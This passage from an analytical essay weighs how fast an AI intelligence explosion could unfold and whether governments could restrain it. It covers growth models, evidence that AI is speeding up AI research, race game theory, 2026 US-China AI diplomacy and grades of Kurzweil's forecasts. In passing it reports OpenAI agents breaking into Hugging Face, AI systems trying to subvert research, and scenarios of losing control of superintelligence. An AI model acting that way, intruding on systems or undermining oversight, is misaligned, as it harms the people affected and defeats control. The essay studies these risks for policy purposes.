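Early restraint also adds more time than late restraint. If a tax or a limit on computing power halves k at the start, the hyperbolic model reaches infinity after eight years instead of four. Halving k at the end of the third year, when one year remains, adds only one year, and halving it six months later adds six months. This makes the Collingridge dilemma worse than usual, because the evidence for acting is best when acting adds the least time. In the exponential model, halving k doubles the time each later doubling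 takes, whenever the government acts.

### How short the loop can get

These equations assume that each gain in knowledge immediately feeds into further research. In practice, people or AI systems have to design, train and test a new system before it can help build the next one. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, calls the length of this cycle the generation time and proves that it determines whether growth can reach infinity. If the generation time never falls below some minimum, only a finite number of cycles fit into any finite period. Each cycle adds a finite amount, so the total stays finite however large the gains are.

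Growth reaches infinity by a fixed date only if generation times shrink so quickly that their sum is finite. If successive generations take a half, a quarter and an eighth of a year, and so on, infinitely many of them fit into one year. If they take 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4 of a year, and so on, the total time grows without limit, so growth never reaches infinity. The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described a case of the first kind in 1985. In his model, AI systems take over the work of making computers faster, so that the first doubling takes two years, the next takes one, and each later doubling takes half as long as the one before. The whole infinite series takes four years.

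Ord thinks it highly unlikely that generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero. He finds it plausible that growth would speed up while AI took over the research, settle into a much faster exponential at machine speed, and finally level off. In the example, if each trip doubles W and takes at least three months, W reaches 32 times its starting value after 48 months instead of becoming infinite. It then multiplies by 16 every year, which would give a legislature hardly any more time to act.

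The length of the feedback loop depends on what AI is improving. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) distinguishes three loops. When AI improves AI software, training a new leading model takes roughly three months, though smaller adjustments take much less time. When AI designs better chips, factories need many months to adopt the designs and produce enough chips. Building more chip factories with AI and robots would take years.

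More efficient AI supplies more research labour, but good ideas become harder to find, and the balance between these effects determines the shape of the growth. In an economic model that Ord sets out, the efficiency A of AI systems improves at a rate proportional to A^(1+λ−β) if the amount of computing hardware stays fixed. λ measures how much extra research labour helps once researchers start duplicating one another's work, and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Growth is hyperbolic if λ is greater than β, exponential if they are equal, and slower than exponential if λ is smaller.

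Davidson and colleagues compare the same two effects by asking how many times output doubles when research input doubles. Progress accelerates if the number is above one. For software they cite a central estimate of 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6, so progress may or may not accelerate. They put the chance of accelerating progress at about 50% for software alone, 75% for software and chip design together, and 90% once AI also automates chip production. In giving these odds, they assume that AI has fully automated the work and deliberately leave out regulation and conflict. The odds describe what would happen if governments did nothing, so they are not evidence that governments would fail.

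The three loops also involve different countries. Davidson and colleagues expect a software explosion to start in the United States, with power concentrated among the owners of AI chips and algorithms. If progress also required better chips, it would involve Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands, and if it required many new factories, China and the Gulf states might play a large part. The slowest route would therefore leave years for a law or a treaty but require more states to take part, while the fastest might need action by only one government but would give it the least time.

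### How much AI already speeds up AI research

Much of the evidence about the present pace comes from one company, Anthropic. *When AI builds itself*, which it published in June 2026, reported that a typical Anthropic engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it counts lines of code rather than their value. In a March poll of 130 of its research staff, the median respondent reported producing about four times as much with its Mythos Preview model as without any AI. Anthropic thinks that figure is somewhat high too.

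Anthropic's models have improved most at well-defined tasks. In one test, the model has to speed up a program that trains a small AI system. Claude Opus 4 averaged about a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to achieve a fourfold speed-up. Judging what to try next is harder for the models. Anthropic selected 129 moments when a researcher had gone off course, and Mythos Preview proposed a better next step in 64% of them. In another 127 moments, when the researcher had chosen well, the models did better only about 20% of the time.

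A gap like this limits the overall gain, by a rule computer scientists call Amdahl's law. If AI makes a share p of the work s times faster and leaves the rest unchanged, the whole job becomes 1/((1 − p) + p/s) times faster. Speeding up 80% of the work tenfold makes the job about 3.6 times faster, and no speed-up of that 80% could make it more than 5 times faster. Anthropic has already seen this effect, since its staff cannot review code as quickly as its models write it.

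METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, investigated Anthropic with deep access to the company. It estimated that by autumn Anthropic's AI progress was running at about twice its historical rate, plausibly 1.3 to 3 times, and that perhaps 80% of the acceleration was due to AI (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*). The comparison period ran from March 2024 to October 2025, and METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration (Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*).

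In August the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group Lifland belongs to, cited a lower estimate from an earlier METR study, in which AI sped up coding by a factor of only 1.04 to 1.2. METR thought this was too low because programmers who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. The November estimate is better evidence here because it concerns the progress of a leading developer rather than the speed of individual programmers.

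Anthropic's own threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress" is met when the company observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and AI is a plausible cause. The company stated in a stock-market filing that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. After reading METR's findings, Cotra (2026) concluded in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the company had probably crossed it already. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the investigation.

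A doubled pace is not yet an intelligence explosion, because growth could stay at the new rate, but a slow legislature would still struggle to keep up. In the earlier example, a permanent doubling of the pace shortens the doubling time from two years to one, and W grows about tenfold over 40 months. That is more than it grows on the hyperbola in the same time, because the hyperbola starts slowly. Ord similarly argues that if AI made research ten times faster and changed nothing else, society would have to absorb a decade of progress every year.

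Waiting for proof of an explosion would also be a mistake, because Ord shows that no finite run of measurements can confirm or rule one out without strong assumptions about the underlying equation. Monthly growth rates of 10%, 20% and 30% look like the start of a hyperbola, but if the pattern continues, the curve never reaches infinity. The choice of measure also matters. Anthropic reports that the length of software tasks AI can complete reliably now doubles about every four months, down from seven. Ord points out that task length could in principle become infinite just because a system had stopped making mistakes on a fairly narrow range of work.

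Governments could get better data by asking companies for it. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) found that existing evidence came mainly from benchmarks, most of them in software engineering, and showed little about whether safety research and human oversight were keeping up. They recommend that governments set up confidential reporting on matters including how companies divide their computing power, how far they rely on AI for high-stakes decisions, and how often AI systems try to subvert the research. Ord would add each company's generation time to the list. This data would help officials notice a change earlier, which in the hyperbolic example is more useful than enforcing a rule quickly at the end.

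### The case for a slow takeoff

In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad argues that growth of this kind is unlikely to last. One reason is that ideas get harder to find. Economists have estimated that keeping up the historical rate of improvement in computer chips takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. Thorstad also expects growth to run into bottlenecks and physical limits. In fields such as computer chess, he notes, exponential increases in computing power have produced only linear gains in performance. He considers accelerating growth over several orders of magnitude an extraordinary claim that needs correspondingly good evidence.

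The growth models already use β to account for ideas getting harder to find, so the objection amounts to a claim that β exceeds λ. Data on computer hardware, the industry Thorstad uses as his example, suggest otherwise. Davidson and colleagues cite figures in which each doubling of research input produced about five doublings of computing power per dollar. The chess argument depends on the scale used to measure skill. Ord explains that players' ratings are logarithmic, so a steady rise in rating means that the odds of beating a given opponent grow exponentially.

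Thorstad has a stronger case about how long such growth could continue, and even Ord expects it to level off. If Thorstad is right, governments face growth roughly like that in the table's exponential column, or slower, and ordinary lawmaking may be good enough. But his argument also allows for a burst of rapid progress that fades after two years, which would be over before a law on the EU's timetable came into force.

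Another argument for a slow takeoff is that experiments take time, however intelligent the experimenter. In *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, Hendrik Luuk tests this with a simulation in which an agent works through a large set of hypotheses, most of them useless, and each test takes a fixed time. The agent's intelligence score is the probability that it picks the most productive hypothesis instead of choosing at random. In this simulation, one agent's speed advantage over another can never exceed the ratio of their scores, so an agent scoring 0.9 is at most nine times as fast as one scoring 0.1. When tests took 100 times as long, to represent physical rather than digital experiments, even an agent that always picked the most productive hypothesis needed 902 units of time to finish, compared with 9.4 in the digital case.

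The ceiling follows from how Luuk defines intelligence, which does not let his agents invent a quicker test. Anthropic's model, however, made a small training program run 52 times faster, which is one way to shorten an experiment. Luuk's finding about official permission may be more useful to governments. When he added ten steps that needed slow authorisation, the cleverer agent's advantage in the digital case fell from 8.6-fold to 2.8-fold, because an agent that wastes little time searching spends most of its time waiting for approval. A licensing rule could therefore slow the most capable systems most, without officials having to measure their intelligence, but it would work only on systems that cannot go ahead without the licence.

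In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor place the delay later in the process. They distinguish between inventing new methods, making products, and adopting those products across an economy. Factories took almost forty years to gain much from electricity, because owners had to reorganise the whole plant around it. Adoption is even slower in medicine and other areas where mistakes kill people, often with good reason. One of their examples is a widely used tool for predicting sepsis, which missed two-thirds of cases when researchers checked it in a hospital.

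On this view, governments have time and already hold much of their leverage, because AI has to be adopted by hospitals, banks and power companies that they regulate. Narayanan and Kapoor oppose keeping powerful AI in a few hands because they think this would concentrate power and leave everyone else less able to cope with attacks.

Their account of the wider economy is persuasive, and Anthropic accepts much of it. *When AI builds itself* concedes that more intelligence cannot show what a drug does over decades of use or bring an election forward. Their account is less persuasive about the laboratories. AI could take over most of Anthropic's coding so quickly because the company was adopting its own product and needed nobody's approval. Some dangers also arise without adoption. No business had decided to buy the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face.

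A government could therefore leave rules on AI in medicine or banking to the usual process and correct them as it gains experience. But it would need to have its powers over what developers do inside their own laboratories ready beforehand.

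## Race models and how rival states have behaved

A government may be able to restrain a takeoff but choose not to, because it fears that a rival will continue alone. Vinge thought that no ban would hold for this reason. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, shows which assumptions underlie that fear.

### The race as a prisoner's dilemma

Suppose two states each choose once between restraining their AI projects and racing to superintelligence, and whichever gets there first will dominate the other. Dominating is worth 100 and being dominated is worth 0. If both race, each has an even chance of winning, which is worth 50. If both hold back, they get the benefits of AI more slowly but neither dominates, which is worth 60 to each. The numbers are invented, and only their order and rough size matter.

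| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | A 60, B 60 | A 0, B 100 |
| **A races** | A 100, B 0 | A 50, B 50 |

If B holds back, A gets 100 by racing and 60 by holding back. If B races, A gets 50 by racing and 0 by holding back. A therefore does better by racing whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both race and get 50 each, although they could have had 60 each by holding back. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Trust does not solve it, because a state that was certain of its rival's restraint would get the highest payoff, 100, by cheating. An agreement would hold only if the penalty for cheating were greater than the 40 a state could gain by it.

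Real rivals often escape such dilemmas because they deal with each other repeatedly and can punish cheating, which is roughly how trade agreements survive. A race to superintelligence might leave no later chance to punish a cheat. States could create such chances by dividing restraint into small steps that each side can check, so that a state that cheated would lose the other's cooperation before it gained a decisive lead.

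President Donald Trump has described the contest in much the same terms as this table. Rendall and colleagues quote him as saying "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!"

### A winner who may lose control

The payoffs from racing fall if a state that rushes to superintelligence has an even chance of losing control of it, and losing control leaves both states with 0. Racing alone is then worth 50 instead of 100, and racing together is worth 25 instead of 50.

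| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | A 60, B 60 | A 0, B 50 |
| **A races** | A 50, B 0 | A 25, B 25 |

If B restrains, A now gets 60 by restraining and only 50 by racing, so it has no reason to cheat. If B races, A still does better by racing. Mutual restraint and mutual racing are both stable, and the outcome depends on what each side expects of the other. This is an assurance game, in which trust does help. If A believes that B will restrain with probability q, restraint is worth 60q to A and racing is worth 50q + 25(1 − q). A should restrain if q is above 5/7, or about 71%.

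The first table turns into the second only if the chance of losing control is above 40%. It would be hard to convince a government that the risk is so high, but the threshold is high because the table treats losing control of AI as no worse than losing to a rival. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang warn in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that officials might think this way, as some did in the Cold War when they said "Better dead than Red". If losing control counts as −100 for both states, a 20% risk is enough to remove the gain from cheating. With those payoffs and a 50% chance of losing control, A needs to be only about 29% confident that B will show restraint. A state that takes the danger seriously can therefore accept much weaker verification.

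If two hurried projects are more dangerous than one, A may do best to hold back even while B races. Suppose the risk of losing control is 30% when one state races and 60% when both do, and losing control again counts as −100. If B races, A's expected payoff is −30 if it holds back and −40 if it races too. Katja Grace had this case in mind when she questioned whether AI is an ordinary arms race.

But each government will act on its own estimate of the risk, and one sceptic can be enough to start a race. In the second game, if A thinks the risk is only 10%, it expects a payoff of 90 from racing alone and 60 from holding back, so it races. B may believe the risk is 50% and still race, because it can see that A will. Experts have not settled how large the risk is. In the 2023 survey of AI researchers, according to Rendall and colleagues, 40% of respondents saw at least an even chance that power-seeking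 AI would emerge by 2043.

### How much safety a racer gives up

In practice, developers choose how careful to be as well as whether to race. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled that choice in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016). Each of n teams has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ and picks a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus s, because precautions take time. The team with the highest score wins, and its AI is safe with probability s. Each team values its own safe AI at 1, a rival's safe AI at 1 − e, and a disaster at 0, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team does not care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's safe AI as bad as a disaster.

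Take the case in which no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. A team that cuts its safety by a tiny amount, d, raises its chance of winning by d/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth es to it, so it gains esd/μ. It also loses d/n, because it wins one race in n and its AI is now less safe. The gain and the loss balance at

s = μ/(ne),

or at s = 1 if the formula gives more than 1. No team can then do better by changing its own level of safety.

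When μ = 1 and two teams are bitter enemies (e = 1), the level of precaution, s, is one half, so the race ends in disaster half the time. Adding a third, equally hostile team raises the risk to two-thirds. Halving the enmity between the original two removes the risk completely, but only because the model assumes that full precautions always work. A larger μ also makes the race safer, because the outcome then depends more on skill and less on cutting corners.

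Information can increase the danger in this model, a result that surprised its authors. If the two bitter rivals know each other's capabilities, the risk of disaster rises from one half to two-thirds. Two teams that know they are almost level also know that a small cut in safety will decide the race, so both keep cutting. This complicates matters for governments that want AI companies to report their progress. Confidential reports to a regulator should do less harm than a public ranking. Inspectors who check how careful each side is being would give rivals information they lack in the model, where nobody can prove they are keeping a promise to be safe.

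### Who enters the race

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman fix the number of teams in advance. *The Race for an Artificial General Intelligence* (2020), by the economists Wim Naudé and Nicola Dimitri, examines which teams would enter. It models the race as an all-pay contest, in which every team pays for its research but only the winner gets the prize. Its main result is that only the most competitive teams take part.

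A simple contest of this sort shows why. Let V be the value of the prize. Each dollar that a team spends yields *a* units of useful research, its rivals produce E units in total, and b measures how hard the problem is. The team's chance of winning is its own research divided by the sum of b, E and its own research. The first dollar therefore raises its chance by a/(b + E), and entering is worthwhile only if

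aV > b + E.

A team with a low *a* stays out. A team is also more likely to stay out if the problem is hard or its rivals are already spending heavily. A tax on the prize lowers V, and costly conditions on developers lower *a*, so a government can use either to drive out weaker teams.

Naudé set out the policies for general readers in the World Economic Forum's *How governments can halt the rise of unfriendly, unstoppable super-AI*. He thought making the competition less intense mattered more than reducing the number of teams, since few could afford to compete. One proposal was a tax that rises with the unfriendliness of the AI, up to a rate that would amount to nationalisation. Another was for governments to offer to buy something close to superintelligence, so that coming second would also be profitable.

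The second prize is a risky way to restrain the race. It may lead teams to cooperate and take fewer chances, but it also rewards research that stops just short of the dangerous system. Naudé and Dimitri conclude that an intermediate prize raises the probability that someone reaches the dominant AI, which makes public control more urgent.

Their prediction of a small field has held up reasonably well for serious contenders, but less well for everyone trying to build AGI. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2020 survey that found 72 AGI projects in 37 countries, some of them run by people who dismissed concerns about safety. The contest model also describes companies better than governments. A tax can make a project unprofitable for a firm, but a government that taxed its own project would only be paying itself. A government that believes its survival is at stake will also fund the project whether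 or not it is profitable.

### A war game

Formal models assume that players calculate correctly, but real officials may not. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) reports on 43 sessions of the role-playing game *Intelligence Rising*, held over four years. Participants played governments and AI companies, chose policies and research investments, and dealt with the consequences facilitators announced. They repeatedly reached international agreements but often had trouble making them last. Cybersecurity mattered a great deal, and an unexpected crisis could change the course of the game.

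This is fairly weak evidence that people placed in a race try to get out of it, as they would in an assurance game. The findings are the facilitators' impressions, and there was no control group. The designers also decided beforehand what each technology would do and how dangerous it was, so players who learned to fear a race may have been learning the rules of the game. Unlike real leaders, the players did not risk losing an army or an election.

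### A government-run project

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *Situational Awareness* that the United States should compete hard to stay ahead. He wrote that a healthy lead would let the country "cash in" part of it on safety work during an intelligence explosion and then set up an international safety regime from a position of strength. Later that year the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project and "dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI.

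The plan makes sense in Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model, where a team that knows it is well ahead has time to be careful. Rendall and colleagues object to the plan's assumptions about how states would behave. China would have to let the United States reach superintelligence without starting a war to prevent it. The United States would then have to intimidate China into accepting its rules, or disarm it with tolerable losses. It would also have to use its lead to work on safety, and they think the Trump administration has shown little concern about whether superintelligence would do what people want.

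A state that owned the project would certainly control more of the process, though not necessarily what the project built. A government can order its own laboratory to report, change direction, slow down or stop, without waiting for a legislature. It may not even need to own the laboratory. *Whether governments will control AGI is important and neglected*, a forum post from March 2025, argues that existing US laws on technology with military uses are broad enough for officials to demand cooperation. In its scenario, a couple of officials turn up at each company to follow its progress informally. Its author claims no legal expertise and had a chatbot list the statutes, so the legal claim needs checking. The post argues more convincingly that a company's staff and leaders live in some country, and could escape a determined government there only if the takeoff was very fast.

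None of this makes the AI itself obedient. OpenAI owned the agents that broke into Hugging Face, and a ministry that owned such agents would have the same technical problem. Rendall and colleagues expect a race to take time away from safety research and to increase secrecy, which might leave fewer outsiders to notice the problem. They also warn that an American monopoly on superintelligence could empower a dictator in the United States.

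According to the forum post, a government takeover would leave fewer independent projects, and so fewer chances of recklessness or misuse, but the remaining race would be between states with a history of distrust. Under Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's formula, a takeover could raise or lower the risk of disaster. With μ = 1, four companies whose enmity is 0.4 run a 37.5% risk. If two governments replace them, the risk rises to 50% if their enmity is 1, but falls to about 17% if it is 0.6. Nationalisation would be safer only if relations between the governments were good enough, and a crash programme to beat a rival is unlikely to improve them.

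### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang oppose a crash programme partly because they expect rivals to attack it. In what they call mutual assured AI malfunction, a state that saw a rival bidding for dominance through AI would sabotage the project. It might begin with covert cyberattacks on the training of new systems and go as far as strikes on data centres. They think this threat could keep the peace, because each side would know about it and hold back.

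In the first payoff table, deterrence works by reducing a lone racer's expected payoff. If sabotage ruins the project with probability d, and a ruined project is worth nothing, racing alone is worth 100(1 − d). This is less than the 60 from mutual restraint when d is above 40%. Deterrence doesn't require either side to trust the other or to believe that AI is dangerous in itself.

Everything then depends on whether a rival could reach 40%, and Rendall and colleagues give reasons to doubt it. Cyberattacks might not be enough. The obvious alternative is to bomb data centres, but the two leading countries both have nuclear weapons, and it is hard to imagine either going to war to stop something that looks harmless. Rendall and colleagues accept that a government might take the risk if its rival were clearly going through an intelligence explosion, much as the United States risked nuclear war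 over the missiles in Cuba.

A rival's progress in AI is also hard to detect. States could count planes and missiles, but they cannot count AI in the same way, and existing tests of its abilities are imprecise. States might notice an intelligence explosion very late if it came from better software running in existing buildings. They might also conclude that one was under way when it was not. Deterrence of this kind would therefore work better against a huge, visible project than against a fast software takeoff, which is the case that most needs deterring.

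### The case for mutual restraint

Rendall and colleagues see three dangers in a race. The United States might lose it. The race might start a war, by pushing states to automate nuclear decisions, by making it unclear who is stronger, or by adding to the tension over Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips. And people might lose control of AI, in which case it would not matter who had been ahead.

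One of their arguments does not depend on the third danger. They cite the political scientist James Fearon, who thinks countermeasures could protect a nuclear deterrent even against superintelligence. Other analysts expect spies to erase any lead quickly. If either is right, the winner of the race could not dominate the loser, and the first table's value of 100 for winning is far too high. If winning is worth less than 60, neither state gains by racing against a rival that holds back, however safe the technology is.

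They also doubt that China is racing the United States to superintelligence. China has not imposed the secrecy and technology controls typical of the nuclear arms race, and it does not publicly talk or act as if it were trying to get there first. They quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that people and organisations in the United States, many in the technology industry, created the story of a Chinese race for superintelligence almost entirely by themselves. They also note that the United States has repeatedly loosened its own limits on chip exports, which is odd if it believes it is in such a race.

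The words "in public" matter because a secret programme would look the same from outside. China's position could also change. Rendall and colleagues fear that talk of a race will provoke one. That could happen in an assurance game, where each side races once it expects the other to.

They propose measures more modest than a moratorium because they doubt that states would accept the monitoring it requires, and they expect better algorithms to eventually make superintelligence possible on widely available hardware. They put more hope in shared safety research, since no state gains if its rival loses control of a superintelligence, and each therefore has a reason to share what it learns about preventing that. During the Cold War, the United States told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that prevent unauthorized use of nuclear weapons.

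The comparison with warhead locks is encouraging but not exact. A lock does not make a warhead more powerful, but a technique that makes AI follow instructions can also make it more useful, so rivals may not want to share it. Safety research also affects where a race leads, but does not slow it. In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's terms, it would help most if it meant that precautions slowed teams down less, so that a team no longer had to choose between being careful and being first.

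### What Washington and Beijing did in 2026

The two governments' conduct gives some idea of which game they think they are playing. China's commerce ministry said that officials held a first dialogue on AI in September 2026, during trade talks in the United States (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). Xi Jinping then paid a state visit to Washington, at the end of which the White House announced a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for communicating about incidents. Some people compared the channel to the "red telephone" of the Cold War (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026).

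In announcing its agreement with China on AI, the White House called the technology "super intelligence", which is the Trump administration's name for all AI. It said both sides had agreed to use the term, but China's State Council wrote "AI" in its own announcement (*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), the two governments also promised to speed up work on military crisis communications.

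Neither government accepted a limit on what it may build. Stan (2026) points out in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* that the White House did not say what would count as an incident. Stan also quotes Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, who wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". By contrast, China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, called a month later for the two countries to discuss "globally applicable rules and standards" (Xinhua, 2026, *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts...*).

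Wang's words are consistent with the view that China would prefer restraint, but he risked nothing by saying them. A state that is behind has an obvious interest in rules that slow the leader, which the leader has an interest in avoiding. A Chinese offer to let inspectors into its data centres would be much better evidence that China wants restraint.

The next session of the dialogue was due in November. On 10 November the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that the dialogue would form part of Trump's meeting with Xi in Shenzhen the following week. A week later the governments had still not said publicly who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert, according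 to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, but it is unclear whether officials also held the session on AI.

According to Bessent, Trump and Xi agreed at their Shenzhen meeting that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that AI should not act on its own in major military operations (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). By 28 November neither side had explained how the arrangement would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

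This understanding addresses one of the dangers that Rendall and colleagues describe, the automation of decisions about war. It limits how armies use AI, but not how fast companies and governments develop it. It would also be hard to verify, since an outsider cannot easily tell whether an officer weighed a machine's recommendation or just approved it.

In the same week, the US Commerce Department tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese customers rent in data centres abroad. Bessent said that American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. He saw no conflict between this and the military agreement. He also said that China was ordering few of Nvidia's H200 chips, the most advanced it can buy under licence, while it tried to build its own industry. He thought China was probably many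 years behind.

A government in a prisoner's dilemma could still talk about risks, pass on warnings and compare tests, because none of these slows its own projects. It would also have reason to limit a rival's chips, because that slows the rival. These events are therefore consistent with the view that both governments will refuse any restraint that would weaken their own position in the race.

But the events do not confirm that view either. In an assurance game, states that distrust each other would also start with steps that require little of them, because they need to learn what to expect before they risk anything. The incident channel suggests that both governments think an AI accident in one country could harm the other, the assumption that separates the second table from the first. The two explanations lead to different predictions. If the governments are racing, the dialogue should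 stall whenever someone proposes a limit that would bind the leader. If they are trying to build trust, they should move on to steps that require each side to give something up and that the other side can check. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

### Agreements without the leading states

Other governments have tried to agree on AI safety without waiting for the United States and China. On 9 November 2026, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They promised to use outside testing "where appropriate" and to share alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk, as The Next Web reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

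Under a race model, an agreement that the two leading states have not joined, such as the Paris Call, should achieve little. However, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed it as companies, so some frontier developers could alert foreign governments even though their own government has made no such promise. That would modestly improve monitoring. It would not restrain anyone, because the companies decide for themselves when testing is appropriate, and Google and Meta would carry on even if a signatory slowed down.

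Two weeks later the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, asked countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, 2026). A year is very fast for diplomacy, though it might still be too slow in a fast takeoff. Guterres can bring states together but has no power to bind them. China has asked for roughly similar global rules. The United States, where the leading developers are based, had already rejected what Kratsios called "a globalist scheme of control".

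## How the forecasts of Kurzweil and Vinge have fared

Vinge and Kurzweil dated many of their forecasts, which makes them easier to check than their claims about governments. Kurzweil made far more of these dated forecasts. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), he described life in 2009, 2019, 2029 and 2099 in the present tense. People who have graded his forecasts have given him scores ranging from 7% to 86%.

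### Scores from 86% to 7%

The highest of these scores is Kurzweil's own. Kurzweil (2010), in *How My Predictions Are Faring*, listed 147 predictions for 2009 from that book and explained his verdict on each. He judged 115 entirely correct and 12 "essentially correct", meaning that he expected them to come true within a year or two, for a total of 127, or 86%. He called 17 partially correct and 3 wrong. His supporters still quote the 86% figure. The entrepreneur Peter Diamandis, who founded Singularity University with him, put it in the headline of *Ray Kurzweil, The Man Who Predicted the Future* (2026).

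Stuart Armstrong, a co-author of the race model *Racing to the Precipice*, thought other people should grade Kurzweil's forecasts. *Assessing Kurzweil* (Armstrong 2013) split the forecasts for 2009 into 172 statements, which nine volunteers rated on a five-point scale from "true" to "false", with "cannot decide" in the middle. A second group, recruited through a website that rewarded volunteers with points, rated them separately. In 2020 Armstrong repeated the exercise with 105 statements about 2019 and 34 assessors, 24 of whom rated every statement.

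| | True or mostly true | Partly true or undecided | False or mostly false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil on 2009 | 86% | 12% | 2% |
| Nine volunteers on 2009 | 42% | 12% | 46% |
| Second group on 2009 | 30% | 13% | 57% |
| 34 assessors on 2019 | 24% | 10% | 65% |

Slightly more than half of the ratings for the 2019 predictions were "false", the lowest available. The assessors agreed unanimously on only five statements, all of which they judged false. After the first round, Armstrong had called Kurzweil "an acceptable prognosticator, with very poor self-assessment".

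The 7% figure comes from the programmer Dan Luu. In 2022 he checked a Wikipedia list of Kurzweil's predictions that Diamandis had cited in support of the 86% figure. The list draws on several books and covers dates from 1985 to 2019. Luu found 59 items clear enough to rate and judged 4 of them correct. Counting three borderline cases as correct would raise the score to 7 out of 62, or 11%. Luu was a strict grader, working alone from other people's summaries. The list also leaves out some of Kurzweil's failures and at least one success, his 1990 forecast that a computer would soon beat the world chess champion, as one did in 1997.

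Luu also objects to adding up all the ratings, as Armstrong did, because the volunteers could skip statements. When Luu instead averaged the ratings for each statement about 2019, only 3 of the 105 came out as "true", but only 32 came out as plainly "false". When assessors disagree about a statement, averaging moves its rating towards the middle, which makes both successes and failures look rarer.

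These percentages mean little without a comparison to other forecasters. The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, has graded 69 of its own forecasts, which looked only one year ahead, and counted 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. Being right about 40% of the time ten years ahead is respectable by comparison, although the two sets of questions may not be equally hard.

### Why the graders disagree

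Graders first have to decide how many predictions a chapter contains. Early in 2010, Kurzweil counted 108 predictions for 2009 and judged 102 of them correct, as John Rennie reported in IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism* (2010). By October, Kurzweil had counted 147 in the same book, and Armstrong later counted 172.

The way a grader splits a passage can change its score. Kurzweil wrote that by 2009 intelligent roads would be in use for long-distance travel, though local roads would still be mostly conventional. Armstrong counted this as two statements, and one volunteer marked the first false and the second true, which gave Kurzweil 50% for a passage whose only surprising claim had failed. Luu fails a whole sentence if any part of it is wrong. He gave Kurzweil no credit for predicting that neural networks and genetic algorithms would be in wide use by 2019, because only neural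 networks were widely used.

Suppose each forecast has four parts, and each part independently has an 80% chance of being right. A grader who scores the parts separately will report about 80% accuracy, while one who counts a forecast as right only if all four parts are will report about 41% (0.8⁴) for the same forecaster.

Four of the predictions for 2009 show how the other disagreements arise.

Kurzweil predicted that in 2009 cables would be disappearing and that components such as displays, printers and microphones would communicate by short-range wireless. He marked this correct because he had not said cables would already be gone. Armstrong called it weakly true, while Luu rejected it and thought it was still false in 2022. The prediction seems half right, since cables were disappearing but most displays and printers still had them in 2009.

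Kurzweil also predicted that people would create most text by dictating to software far more accurate than human transcribers. He rated this prediction "partially correct" because a dictation app had become popular on the iPhone in December 2009, though he conceded that dictation did not account for most text. Both halves of the prediction were wrong, so it should be marked false. Software matched professional transcribers on a standard test about seven years later, but people kept typing.

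A third prediction was that in 2009 telephones that translate speech would be "commonly used for many language pairs". Kurzweil judged this essentially correct, but much of his evidence was new phone apps, including one for Spanish and English released in October 2009. A few new apps do not amount to common use, and Luu considers the technology of the time basically hopeless. The prediction was false for 2009 and came true perhaps a decade late.

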